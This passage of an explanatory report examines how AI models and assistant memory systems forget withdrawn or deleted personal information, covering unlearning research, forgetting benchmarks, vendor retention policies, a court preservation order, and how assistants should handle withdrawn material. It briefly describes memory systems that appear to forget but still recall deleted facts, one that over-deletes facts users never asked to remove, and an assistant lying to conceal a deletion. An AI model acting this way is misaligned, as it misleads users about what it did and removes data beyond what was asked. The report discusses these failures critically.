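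This is probably the best answer so far to the compression problem, but it is less convincing as proof of erasure. To check that the knowledge was gone, Sadhu and colleagues measured how much the responsible parts of the network had changed, on a scale where 0 means intact and about 1 means dismantled. Their method scored 1.14, but changing the same number of randomly chosen weights scored 0.74, so a high score doesn't show that a method found the right place. They also tested a broad subject, hazardous biology, which may be easier to locate than one sentence about one person.

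Wang and colleagues simulate the rounding during unlearning so that the forgetting survives it. In one comparison on the news test, ordinary gradient ascent with a retain term left a score of 50.1 for forgotten knowledge at 4 bits. Their method lowered that score to 28.3, but it also lowered the score for knowledge the model should have kept, from 47.7 to 32.8.

A real company would also receive requests one after another. *FIT to Forget* shows that ordinary gradient ascent badly damages a model after 25 requests in a row, partly because similar requests repeatedly suppress the same common words. The paper's method filters out repetition between requests, chooses a gentler or harsher technique for each one and changes only the most relevant layers. It handled up to 300 requests and resisted retraining and compression better than earlier methods. But the researchers had GPT-4o invent the personal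 details and then taught them to the models, a kind of test that may overstate how durable the forgetting is.

### Can a company prove that it deleted something?

Suppose a company tells the woman that its model has forgotten her post. She can ask the assistant about herself, but a polite non-answer is equally consistent with removal and suppression. Tiwary and colleagues propose that the company should be able to produce evidence, which they call auditability. For each text, the company compares the original model with the unlearned one:

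gap = average over the words of (log p₀ − log p)

The gap is large if the unlearned model assigns the text a much lower probability than the original did. The company then calculates an audit score, which is the chance that a randomly chosen deleted text has a larger gap than a randomly chosen kept one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

Researchers tested eleven methods for making a model forget information about invented authors. They judged each method by how well the model forgot, how much other knowledge it kept, whether outsiders could tell what it had forgotten, and whether the company could audit the forgetting. No method passed all four tests.

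Their remedy has two stages. First, if a method leaves too small a gap, they train the unlearned model further to widen it. Second, when a user asks a question, the *original* model drafts an answer. If the gap is too large, the system rejects the draft and tries again without the offending words. With the largest set of invented authors, this raised the average audit score from 0.944 to 0.997 and the score for kept knowledge from 0.631 to 0.955. On the news test, where the forgotten and kept articles overlap more, the score for kept knowledge fell from 0.569 to 0.380.

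This works fairly well as suppression, but the company would still be answering users with a model that had learned from the woman's post. The audit shows that a second model treats the post differently, but not that the information is gone. She would also have to trust the company's calculation, because only the company has both models.

*Unlearning at Scale* takes a more promising approach by auditing the deletion procedure. No one can prove from the finished weights that a model never saw a text, but records of the starting model, the deleted items and each later step let someone check that the company carried out the deletion it described. An outside auditor would need access to those records, and the records wouldn't cover copies in backups or caches. They could also reveal who had asked for deletion if the company labelled the items with people's names.

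### When other people published the same fact

Even perfect removal of the woman's post might not stop a model from naming her illness. If her brother wrote about it on his own page, a model retrained without her post could still learn it from that page. The woman would see this as a failure, but Yoon and colleagues count it as correct behaviour because the developer removed the data it set out to remove.

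The developer could search for and remove every page that mentions her illness. But her brother hasn't withdrawn his page, and the search would probably miss paraphrases. Removing everything about the disease would make the assistant worse at helping other patients.

A model can also guess information that has been removed. Bogen and colleagues describe a model that was retrained without one person's data but still reveals something about that person's health, because a user supplies a few details and the model has learned from data about similar people. The guess might also be wrong. Yoon and colleagues accept that removing information can make a model more likely to invent an answer. If a woman had her diagnosis removed, for example, the assistant might give her a different one. So a developer that removes a private fact should also train the model not to guess at it.

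Unlearning also does nothing about cached copies of the post, which the assistant may still retrieve.

### Traces of what was removed

Unlearning can also draw attention to what it removed, much as deleting a post can. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, found that it leaves detectable traces in a model's behaviour and internal workings. Some show up even in answers to questions unrelated to the forgotten material. *ForgetMark* (2026) uses such traces to let owners recognise their models later, by making the models forget chosen phrases.

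Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, study the risk that an outsider could work out which items a developer had deliberately removed. This is a more serious risk to the woman than an outsider knowing only that something was removed, which does her little harm. If a model answers questions about most people normally but can't answer questions about the woman's health, a stranger might infer that she had something to hide.

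Even exact unlearning, which means retraining a model without the deleted data, can leave that data recoverable. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes how someone who can query both the old model and the retrained one can use the differences between them to help extract the data. Outsiders can query both if the developer has released the weights of each. A developer that replaces a hosted model should therefore withdraw the old version, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

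### What this means for an assistant

A developer's most dependable option is to leave the woman's post out of the next training run, which means checking old crawls for deletions first. This doesn't change the models already in use. The developer can try unlearning on those, but it shouldn't promise her that the information is gone. Unless it can afford exact unlearning, it will have to rely mainly on suppression and on training the assistant to defer to withdrawals.

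A filter that checks answers before users see them is the more direct of the two, but Bogen and colleagues point out that a system often has to keep information about something in order to recognise and suppress it. To catch the woman's diagnosis in any wording, the company might need a record linking her name to her illness, and a leak of such records would expose everyone who had asked for privacy. A cruder filter could block her name altogether, which is how ChatGPT became unable to give users the name David Mayer.

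An assistant could learn to defer to people who withdraw information without needing a list of what to forget. For example, it could leave out a private person's diagnosis whenever it has good reason to think that she took it back, though it would first have to find out about the withdrawal. Training this habit also changes the model's weights, so compression or further training might weaken it, and developers should test the version they release.

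Neither adding a filter nor training a model to withhold information removes that information from the model. This matters most for open-weight models, because someone who downloads one can run it without the developer's filter and retrain it to stop withholding the information.

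## Can an assistant drop what its own user asks it to forget?

Information should be much easier to delete from an assistant's memory of a user than from its weights, because the developer stores that memory separately, mostly as text. A user's request to forget something is also the clearest case for deference. The request comes from the account that supplied the information, so the assistant doesn't have to interpret an error page or guess who the owner is. The public rarely has any interest in a private chat, so even a defender of the record view has little reason to object. The user is the person most likely to lose out. He might ask an assistant to forget a nut allergy and later get a recipe with almonds in it. The assistant can guard against that by checking what he means before it deletes anything.

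In practice, assistants often keep some of what users ask them to forget, because by then the information is in several places.

### How memory spreads a fact

*Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes how a typical memory system works:

1. The user sends new messages.
2. The system searches its store for related memories, usually by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.
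3. A language model reads the new messages, a few recent ones and the memories that the search found.
4. The model writes new memories, such as a fact, an update to an older fact or a summary of the session.
5. The system adds the new memories to its index, so that later searches can find them.

The model reads old memories before it writes new ones, so one remark can end up in many memories. In the paper's test run, a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. Deleting the original message leaves those memories in place, and backups may hold more copies. One version of mem0, a memory system for AI agents, copied the text of each deleted memory into a history table.

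Deleting only the original record can do almost nothing to remove the information from an assistant's summaries. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), the summaries kept as much of it as when nothing was deleted. Rewriting the summary from cleaned records, deleting it, or replacing it with a redaction marker each stopped the leak completely in the tests. Knowing which copies exist is harder. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a user profile, for instance, can keep a claim after the conversation behind it is gone.

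Later replies can also reveal a deleted fact. In an example from Olga Ohrimenko's paper *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, a user says that they live in Paris. Deleting the two messages that say so leaves two later replies that still reveal where the user lives. Ohrimenko would therefore also delete every reply the model wrote with the deleted message in its input, and every reply that drew on those replies. This is thorough, but if a chatbot gives its model the whole conversation each time, deleting an early message means deleting nearly everything after it. Her system gives the model only the most relevant earlier messages, so that fewer replies depend on any one of them.

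Some systems give old memories a lower priority instead of deleting them, and *Always-On Agents* points out that the right question can still bring such a memory back. Others only tell the model not to mention something. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, found that a model disclosed fewer deleted answers when its memory was edited than when it was only instructed to forget.

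### Does asking work?

Two benchmarks from October 2026 measured how well memory systems forget. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called Bemula, in which a system has to remove what the user names and keep everything else.

The researchers used language models to invent 50 people with about 60 facts each, plan a series of conversations for each person and write the dialogue, which averages 738 turns. They then inserted 135 requests to forget and generated 1,742 test questions.

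| What the user asks the system to forget | Example | Requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One fact | A medical check-up in December 2024 | 32 |
| Several facts | A study plan and a favourite cycling trail | 23 |
| A whole category | Everything about the user's finances | 26 |
| Something the system could infer | How long the user has lived at their address | 13 |
| A period | Everything from around June 2024 | 20 |
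| An outdated fact, with a replacement | Old restaurant preferences, now Italian only | 21 |

Each conversation also has a control version, with small talk in place of the request. Except for replacements, a system gets credit for forgetting only if it could answer the same question in the control version, so a system that never stored the fact gets none.

Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems, along with a model that had no separate memory and reread the whole conversation each time. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each one forgot what it should have, and the percentage on which it still recalled an unrelated fact.

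| System | Forgot, with GPT-5.6-Luna | Kept the rest, with GPT-5.6-Luna | Forgot, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kept the rest, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole conversation | 26.8 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 46.0 |
| Naive RAG | 14.7 | 67.3 | 12.5 | 64.7 |
| LangMem | 37.9 | 20.0 | 40.6 | 74.0 |
| Mem0 | 8.5 | 80.0 | 17.0 | 86.7 |
| A-MEM | 33.0 | 59.3 | 29.5 | 54.0 |
| LightMem | 17.9 | 88.0 | 12.9 | 94.0 |
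| SimpleMem | 16.1 | 82.7 | 17.9 | 84.7 |

With a third and weaker model, Qwen3-32B, none of the five systems tested forgot more than 14.7%.

On the strictest measure, the best system passed two of the 135 requests (1.5%). To pass, a system had to forget the information, resist five kinds of probing for it, remain able to learn similar facts and answer three unrelated questions. The test is severe, since failing to recall one unrelated fact was enough to fail, but the scores for forgetting alone were also poor.

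Most of the systems had no way to act on the request. Naive RAG stored the request as another memory. Mem0 could delete facts but seldom did, and its wrong answers usually repeated word for word what the user had asked it to forget. LangMem did delete facts, but with GPT-5.6-Luna it also deleted some that nobody had asked it to remove, including a user's street address. Over-deletion only partly explains its score of 20.0, because with that model it remembered only about half of the tested facts even when nobody had asked it to forget anything. DeepSeek, which read the whole conversation, often denied having any information, even about unrelated facts.

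Replacing an old fact worked best. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 62% of the time, but probing usually brought back the old value.

These are systems that developers build into assistants, and the users were invented. The requests were all chat messages, so the results don't show what happens when someone presses a delete button in ChatGPT or Claude.

### Working out a deleted fact

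Deleting every copy of a fact may still not be enough. Suppose a man tells his assistant that he has type 2 diabetes, then asks it to forget the diagnosis. It deletes the message and every summary that mentions diabetes, but keeps two other memories:

- He asked for a reminder to collect a finger-prick kit from the pharmacy.
- He changed his diet and wants dinners with much less sugar and starch.

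The kit could be for his mother, and many people eat less sugar to lose weight. But together the two make diabetes a good guess, and the assistant might guess it the next time he asks for a restaurant.

Deleting either memory would make the guess much weaker. The reminder is the better one to delete, because it's useless after he has been to the pharmacy, while he still wants the dinners. But if he asked for a second reminder a month later, the assistant would have to delete both reminders or the diet change.

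Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MEMCUT*, built the other October benchmark around this problem. They call any smallest combination of memories that gives away a secret a sufficient set. A deletion succeeds if it removes

every message that states the secret, and at least one memory from every sufficient set.

With two reminders, the sufficient sets are {first reminder, diet} and {second reminder, diet}. Deleting the diet change breaks both.

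MemCut has 456 secrets in 15 long fictional conversations, each covering one to three months of someone's work, family and social life. The researchers designed the secrets by hand and had GPT-6 write the dialogue. One secret is that the user's company has hired a firm owned by the wife of the company's own chief financial officer. Separate messages reveal which firm the company hired, who owns it, who the owner's husband is and what his job is.

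Each secret has about eight such messages that hint at it, spread over about eight sessions. The model that checked the data couldn't infer the secret from any single message, but it got the right answer 96–99% of the time when it saw them together. On average, about 16 different sets of these messages are each enough to reveal a secret. Deleting three well-chosen messages is usually enough to leave every set incomplete, and no secret requires deleting more than five.

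Zhang and colleagues tested five memory designs with four models each. They measured how often a model could answer a multiple-choice question about the secret, both when it used the system's own search and when they gave it all the surviving evidence. The ranges cover all 20 combinations.

| Stage | Recovered through the system's own search | Recovered from all surviving evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
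| Before any deletion | 48–96% | 94–100% |
| After deleting the messages that state the secret | 17–77% | 85–99% |
| After ten more deletions, chosen by search ranking | 10–44% | 48–86% |
| After ten more deletions, chosen by a language model | 4–33% | 39–76% |

The last two rows are alternatives. In both, the system chose from the 20 messages its search ranked closest to the request. An assistant that can't answer may therefore have failed to find the evidence, and a developer who later improved its search could make a "forgotten" secret available again.

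The 20 candidates contained only about half of a secret's evidence, because a message about a dinner shares few words with a request about a contract. In a smaller test, letting the model choose its ten deletions from 60 candidates lowered recovery by 12.5 to 23.9 points, whereas deleting all 20 original candidates lowered it by at most 6.5. Most of the deletions were also unnecessary. In three of the designs, an average of only 3.6 of the ten messages the model chose were evidence.

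Zhang and colleagues gave every secret a complete trail, which many real secrets may not have. The results in the right-hand column also depend on somebody having already gathered all the remaining evidence, so they are a better guide to what a determined search could find than to what an assistant would mention in an ordinary chat.

### Should "forget this" cover the inference?

Xie and colleagues accept two ways of forgetting an inferred fact. The assistant can delete the memories behind it, or keep them and never state the conclusion. The man with diabetes would probably prefer the second, since he still wants suitable dinners. The user who mentioned the chief financial officer's wife might prefer the first, because a colleague with access to the assistant could otherwise piece the story together.

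A note telling the assistant not to infer diabetes would record the diagnosis, just as a filter on its answers would. So it would be safer for the assistant not to guess at any user's health unless that user raises it.

This user is present, unlike the woman who deleted her post, so the assistant can ask him. It could tell him that it could still guess the diagnosis from his pharmacy reminder and dinner plans, and offer to delete those too. It should ask straight away, because raising the subject a week later would show that it hadn't forgotten. If he doesn't answer, a reasonable default is to keep the useful memories but not state or act on the deleted diagnosis.

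### What ChatGPT and Claude tell users

Commercial assistants probably do better than the systems in Bemula when people use their deletion controls, but not perfectly. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) gave the details of invented users to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. Deleting everything greatly reduced what the assistants revealed, but all five still leaked something. The memory shown to users also left out about 20% of what the assistants had stored, so clearing the visible list may not delete everything.

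OpenAI and Anthropic make similar promises about deleted chats, in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. The chat disappears from the user's history immediately, and the company deletes it from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions:

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chats the company may keep longer | Those it has already de-identified and separated from the account | De-identified chats for up to five years, if the user allowed training |
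| Security and safety | As long as security obligations require | Up to two years for chats flagged as breaking its rules |
| Legal duties | As long as the law requires | As long as the law requires |

Anthropic also tells users that deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but not out of training runs in progress or models it has already trained.

ChatGPT users can also mark remembered information "Don't mention this again", but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that this doesn't delete the source. The option suppresses the information, which a user could easily mistake for deleting it.

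Entries in Claude's newer memory remain after the user deletes the chat they came from, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. ChatGPT's saved memories work the same way. Claude's older version removed deleted conversations from its memory summary, as Anthropic explained in August 2026. The change is worse for users who assume that deleting a chat also deletes what Claude remembered from it. But users can now read and delete each remembered topic, and Claude doesn't save health topics to memory by default.

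### When a court orders a company to keep deleted chats

In 2025 the exception for legal duties applied to most ChatGPT users. The New York Times and other news publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence. In January, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve all its output logs. She asked whether OpenAI could instead separate or anonymise the chats users had asked it to delete.

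By May 2025, OpenAI still hadn't said that it would keep deleted chats. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, then ordered it to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it. She wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

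The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most developers using OpenAI's API, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, or API customers whose contracts stop OpenAI from storing their data at all. OpenAI called the demand an overreach and appealed.

The two sides later agreed that OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted data would end on 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires OpenAI to hold what it had already preserved, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI must also keep preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of listed web domains, wherever the users are.

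So if someone in Ohio deleted a chat in June 2025, OpenAI may have kept it long after the usual 30 days. In October 2025, OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the preserved data, and that it wasn't giving the data to the Times or the court at that time. In March 2026, Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs dated from before OpenAI added a filter against reproducing protected books and articles. It is unclear whether they included any deleted chats.

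## When should an assistant use, flag or leave out withdrawn material?

The table lists, from least to most deferential, five ways an assistant can respond when it learns of a withdrawal. In each row, a stranger has asked what the woman in the March example has written about herself online.

| Response | What the stranger learns | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use it silently | Her diagnosis, as if the post were still up | It undoes her deletion |
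| Use it with notice | Her diagnosis, and that she deleted the post | It also suggests that she is hiding something |
| Answer from other sources | Her job and her published articles | The user may miss something they need |
| Mention the withdrawal without repeating the contents | That she deleted a post about her health | The user can guess the rest |
| Decline without confirming that anything existed | That the assistant doesn't discuss private people's health | The user can't tell whether there was anything to find |

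Deferring more to the owner doesn't always protect them better. The third response does the woman no harm. The fourth defers more, but it reveals to a stranger a health problem she would rather keep quiet.

### Refusals that reveal

The last response protects her only if the assistant also gives it when it has nothing to withhold. The CIA faced this problem in the 1970s, when the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked for records of its attempts to stop the press from reporting on the Glomar Explorer, a ship it had used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. Admitting it had such records would have confirmed the story, so the agency refused to confirm or deny that any existed. US agencies still call this a Glomar response.

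A calculation with illustrative numbers shows why consistency matters. Suppose users ask an assistant about the health of 1,000 private people, and it has a deleted post about an illness for 20 of them. It always declines to answer about those 20. It also declines for some of the other 980, and says it found nothing about the rest.

| Share of the other 980 for whom it also declines | Probability that a refusal means there is a deleted post |
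| --- | --- |
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 20 ÷ 118 ≈ 17% |
| 50% | 20 ÷ 510 ≈ 4% |
| All | 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2% |

In the last row, a refusal reveals nothing, because the probability of a deleted post was already 2% before anyone asked. Declining at random gives much less protection than it seems to, because a user can ask again. If the assistant tosses a coin each time for the other 980, only about one of them will get ten refusals in a row. A user who gets ten refusals can then be about 95% sure that there is a deleted post.

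An assistant should decide whether to decline based on the kind of question and the kind of person, never on whether it has a deleted post. ChatGPT's block on the name David Mayer drew attention partly because it applied to so few names.

A uniform rule of refusal can withhold information that people want shared. An athlete who talks openly about her diabetes to raise money for research would probably want an assistant to mention it. The assistant can make an exception when the person's own live pages still give the information. This doesn't expose anyone else, as long as everyone without such a page gets the same refusal. An assistant that displays its searches or lists its sources must also keep the deleted page out of them, or a stranger can read the answer there.

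### What honesty rules out

If the assistant told the stranger that the woman is in good health, or that it found nothing, nobody would suspect a deleted post. Such a lie would be the easiest way to protect her, but a user who catches it has less reason to believe the assistant the next time it reports finding nothing, perhaps about a drug's side effects.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness as a default that only explicit instructions can override. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) asks a model that can't fulfil an instruction to say so explicitly and then attempt the rest. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the October 2026 version adds that a model shouldn't claim to have deleted or forgotten something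 unless it knows this is true.

Leaving something out is usually honest, because nobody expects a short answer about a person to contain everything. If the stranger then asks, "Is that all you found?", the assistant can't honestly say yes, but it can explain that it leaves out health, home addresses and similar details about private people, which is true whoever the question is about.

Leaving out withdrawn material misleads the user if they are likely to act on a false belief as a result. For example, a patient might ask whether a drug works, and the assistant might leave out a retracted trial but cite a review that relied mainly on it. The assistant has to mention the retraction here, because even if everything in the answer were accurate, the patient would think the evidence was sound.

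### Lawyers who receive a document by mistake

In a large lawsuit, a party may hand over so many documents that it includes some by accident. The worst mistakes involve privileged documents, such as confidential letters between a client and a lawyer, which the other side has no right to see. Three American rules cover what happens after such a mistake.

| Rule | When it applies | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
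| American Bar Association Model Rule 4.4(b) | A lawyer knows, or reasonably should know, that someone sent a document by mistake | The lawyer must promptly notify the sender |
| Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(5)(B) | The sender claims privilege over something it has already handed over | The recipient must promptly return, set aside or destroy every copy, and must not use or disclose it until somebody resolves the claim |
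| Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b) | A court has to decide whether the mistake ended the privilege | The privilege survives if the disclosure was inadvertent and the sender took reasonable care beforehand and prompt, reasonable steps afterwards |

The model rule binds lawyers only where a state has adopted it. Under the second rule, a recipient who has already passed the document on must take reasonable steps to get it back. A recipient who doubts the claim may give the document to the judge under seal.

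Under the second rule, the recipient has to stop using a document before anyone proves it is privileged. That is reasonable because setting a document aside is easy to reverse and a judge can settle the dispute. An assistant could leave out a disputed passage while somebody checks the claim, but it has no judge, so the omission will become permanent unless the developer reviews such claims. Someone who posts a forged withdrawal notice on a forum also risks very little, whereas a court can punish lawyers who invent a claim.

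Privilege protects the communication but not the facts in it. If a letter reveals that a factory ignored a safety warning, the other side can't use the letter but can still question the factory's manager about the warning. This is similar to the third response in the table, in which an assistant sets aside the withdrawn text and looks for the same information elsewhere. That approach suits business documents better than the woman's diagnosis, because she would be just as unhappy if the assistant found the diagnosis through her brother's page.

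These rules are about accidents, but she published her post on purpose. They are a much better fit for the repository that Lasso briefly made public by mistake.

### Newspapers that change old stories

Newspapers have a problem closer to hers, because people ask them to change accurate stories that the papers published deliberately. In January 2021 The Boston Globe started Fresh Start, a program that lets people named in older stories appeal to the paper. Nieman Reports describes the program's central question as whether a single mistake should define someone for life.

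The Globe can update a story, make it harder to find through Google or remove names, according to New England Public Media's *Offering To Revise Archives* (2021). An update is similar to a notice, since readers still see the story along with what happened later. Removing a name protects the person more but still leaves the event on record. Poynter (2021) reports that the Globe sets a higher bar for public figures and serious crimes, and also considers requests about embarrassing behaviour that wasn't criminal.

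A committee of ten newsroom employees meets every month to review the appeals. By June 2021 it had received 70 to 80, or roughly 15 a month, according to ONA Student Newsroom (2021). Gregory Lee, a senior editor at the paper, said the committee reviews every case but doesn't necessarily act on it, so the number of successful appeals may be lower.

The Reynolds Journalism Institute questions who has the knowledge and agency to make a request. It suggests that newsrooms work with the clinics that help people clear their criminal records. The objection is stronger for AI companies, because people can easily find an old news story about themselves but may never see what an assistant tells a landlord. A general rule in the assistant would also cover people who never make a request.

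An assistant can't copy the committee, though. Ten editors can discuss a letter about a lost job offer, but an assistant usually sees one question from one user, so the developer has to make most of these judgements in advance. The assistant can at least respect the Globe's decision by preferring the current story to an old copy that still has the name.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

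In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it was available online. A model could give out a public official's office telephone number but not a personal one. A model that follows this rule should withhold the woman's diagnosis from a stranger in both May and September, so the deletion hardly matters. The deletion matters more for material that isn't especially sensitive, such as an old opinion or an unflattering story about a former boss.

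OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it describes the new version as organised around five values, including harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that the description of the top-level rules, which neither users nor developers can override, now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information. He thinks this was a bad change because the same passage puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm.

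The new version also adopts contextual integrity, the theory behind the context view. KIberblick describes an example in which a user once told the model that she was pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. That case is easy, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An example about a journalist who wants to quote a deleted post would have been more instructive.

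Two parts of the October 2025 version are relevant to withdrawn material. One lets models work on sensitive text that a user provides, on the grounds that someone who already has the text gains little from a translation or summary. In OpenAI's example, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, and the model should comply. But the model may not use a link or title from the user to fetch content it would otherwise withhold. So it could summarise the woman's post for a friend who pasted it in, but this exception wouldn't let it retrieve the post for someone who had only the link.

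The other part gives text from web pages and tools no authority by default. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) explains that models may sometimes give relevant tool output implicit authority if this fits what the user wants. Under this approach, a model treats a line on a web page such as "AI systems must not discuss this article" as evidence of what somebody wants but doesn't have to obey it, which limits what a forger can achieve.

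Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Claude's new constitution* says the company's founding document for Claude offers advice on difficult trade-offs, such as balancing honesty with compassion and the protection of sensitive information. The January 2026 document includes both privacy and access to information among the things Claude should weigh. It comes close to banning lying absolutely but lets Claude decline to share information.

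Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published a rule on what a model should do when an owner withdraws something they had made public. Claude could reason about such a case from general values, which may suit unusual situations but makes its answers harder to predict. OpenAI could add an explicit rule, and users could then check whether its models follow it. Both companies warn that their models don't always behave as intended. In *Claude's constitution*, Anthropic promises to be open about where its models fall short, for example in the reports it publishes with new models.

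### What the answer should depend on

The lawyers' rules, the Globe's practice and the companies' documents have much in common, and together they suggest seven factors. Several are also among OpenAI's criteria for removal requests.

| Factor | Favours using the material | Favours leaving it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who withdrew it | Someone with no claim, or an institution | The person it describes |
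| Why | To escape criticism | To protect someone, or to undo an accident |
| Public role | The person holds or seeks power | The person is private |
| Harm | Repeating it would hurt nobody much | It could cost someone a job, a home or their safety |
| The user's purpose | The user needs it for a decision or for protection | The user wants to target someone |
| How sure the assistant is | It has only an error page | The owner has confirmed the withdrawal |
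| Who supplied the text | The user pasted it in | The assistant would have to reveal it |

The reason for a withdrawal often determines which response is best, since notice suits a false claim better than a private fact.

Certainty can be put into a rough formula. Let p be the probability that the owner withdrew the material, H the harm that leaving it out would prevent if she did, and L the loss to the user. Leaving it out is worthwhile if

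p × H > L, or equivalently p > L ÷ H

Suppose H is 20 and L is 1 for the woman's diagnosis. The assistant should then leave the diagnosis out once p exceeds 5%. A bare error page would be enough, since it gave a probability of about 15% in the earlier example. For a recipe, H might be 0.5 and L might be 1, so even certainty would not justify leaving it out. Nobody can measure H and L this precisely, but the comparison shows why an assistant shouldn't require the same level of proof for everything.

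An assistant needs more evidence to tell the user that material was withdrawn than to leave it out, because the claim may be wrong. Leaving out a sound paper deprives the user of one source, but wrongly saying that the journal retracted it damages the authors' reputations. An assistant that has found nothing but an error page should therefore say only that the page is no longer at its old address.

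The user's purpose is the hardest factor to use, because anyone can claim to be a worried friend. The section on illicit behaviour in the October 2025 Model Spec also tells models never to ask about a user's intent just to decide whether to refuse. Purpose should count mainly when the task itself makes it clear, such as when a user wants help with a police report.

### Seven cases

The table shows how a fairly strict defender of each view would answer. The views rest on the owner's consent, the public record, the context in which the information was first shared, and notice to the user.

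| Case | Consent | Record | Context | Notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A stranger asks about the woman's deleted post | Leave it out | Repeat it | Leave it out | Repeat it and mention the deletion |
| A politician has deleted a statement | Leave it out | Repeat it | Repeat it | Repeat it and mention the deletion |
| A company has made a repository with passwords in it private | Leave out everything | Discuss the code | Leave out the passwords and probably the code | Discuss the code and mention the change |
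| A journal has retracted a drug trial | Discuss it, since the editor asked only for a warning | Discuss it along with the retraction | Discuss it with a warning | Discuss it with a warning |
| A government has removed a dataset | Leave it out | Use it | Use it | Use it and mention the removal |
| A newspaper has corrected a story | Use only the new version | Keep both versions available | Use the new version | Use the new version and mention the correction |
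| A user pastes in a deleted post that threatened her | The author and the user disagree | Help her | Help her | Help her and record the deletion |

Once the woman has withdrawn her post, the assistant can still answer questions about her career from other sources, but it should refuse questions about her health in the same way it does for any private person. The drawback is that it would refuse her too, because it can't confirm who she is. She couldn't learn from the assistant whether it still has her post, so the company needs a separate way to tell her. If she later publishes a memoir about her illness, the assistant can discuss the memoir.

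With the politician, the assistant should quote the statement, give its date and mention that it was deleted. It should check for a corrected version posted soon afterwards and shouldn't guess at the motive, because the politician may have been fixing a typo. Not everything a politician posts is a public matter, though. If the same politician deleted a post about a daughter's eating disorder, the assistant should treat the daughter as it treats any private person.

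An assistant should leave the repository's passwords out of every answer. Even a defender of the record view can accept this, since a password adds nothing to public debate and a thief could use it against the company's customers. It is less clear whether the assistant should use the code. If the repository was public for an hour by accident, the reasoning behind Rule 502(b) supports leaving the code out too. If the company had offered it under an open licence for years, programmers who rely on it should still get help with their copies. When an employee asks whether any company secrets have leaked, the assistant should tell her that a search engine still holds a copy and that the company should replace its passwords, without printing them. Mentioning a withdrawal without repeating the contents is the best response here because it helps the owner, although it is a poor response for the woman's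 post.

All four views largely agree that the assistant should mention the trial's retraction and look for other evidence. It should also check whether the reviews it cites relied on the trial. If a user asks only for a list of effective treatments, the assistant can leave the trial out of its evidence without discussing it, unless the user seems to have heard of it.

With the government dataset, as with the deleted federal health pages, the assistant should use a dated archived copy and tell the user that the file is no longer on the agency's site. It should say the agency removed the file deliberately only if it has evidence. Before using the data, it should check whether the agency issued a corrected version and whether any rows could identify people, as a table of rare diseases by village may do even without names.

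Suppose the newspaper's original story named the wrong man as a murder suspect. An assistant summarising the case should use the corrected version and leave his name out, since even saying that the paper first named him by mistake would connect him with the murder again. But if a user asks, "Wasn't he the one they arrested?", the assistant should answer that the paper had named the wrong man and corrected the story, because silence would leave the user believing something false about him. A media researcher studying the paper's errors may need both versions.

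In the last case, a woman pastes in a post in which a former partner threatened to come to her house. She says he deleted it an hour later, and she wants to report it to the police. Although he wrote and withdrew the post, she was its target, so her claim to use it is plainly stronger. She also supplied the text herself, so the assistant reveals nothing to her by using it. The assistant should help her write the report, keeping his exact words and including the times she gives for the post and its deletion. It can't confirm that the post is genuine, but it doesn't need to, since the report can present it as her account and the police can investigate. It should also suggest that she keep her original screenshot and ask the police to request the deleted post from the platform before the platform's copy disappears.

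## How could an assistant be trained and tested to do this?

A developer could build deference into an assistant by filtering the documents the assistant retrieves, training the model on examples of a written rule, or training it on people's choices between pairs of answers.

| Method | What it can do | What it can't do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter on retrieval | Drop or label a source before the model reads it | Change the weights, or affect text that a user pastes in |
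| Written rule with examples | Give the model reasons that it can apply to new cases | Tell the model that somebody withdrew something |
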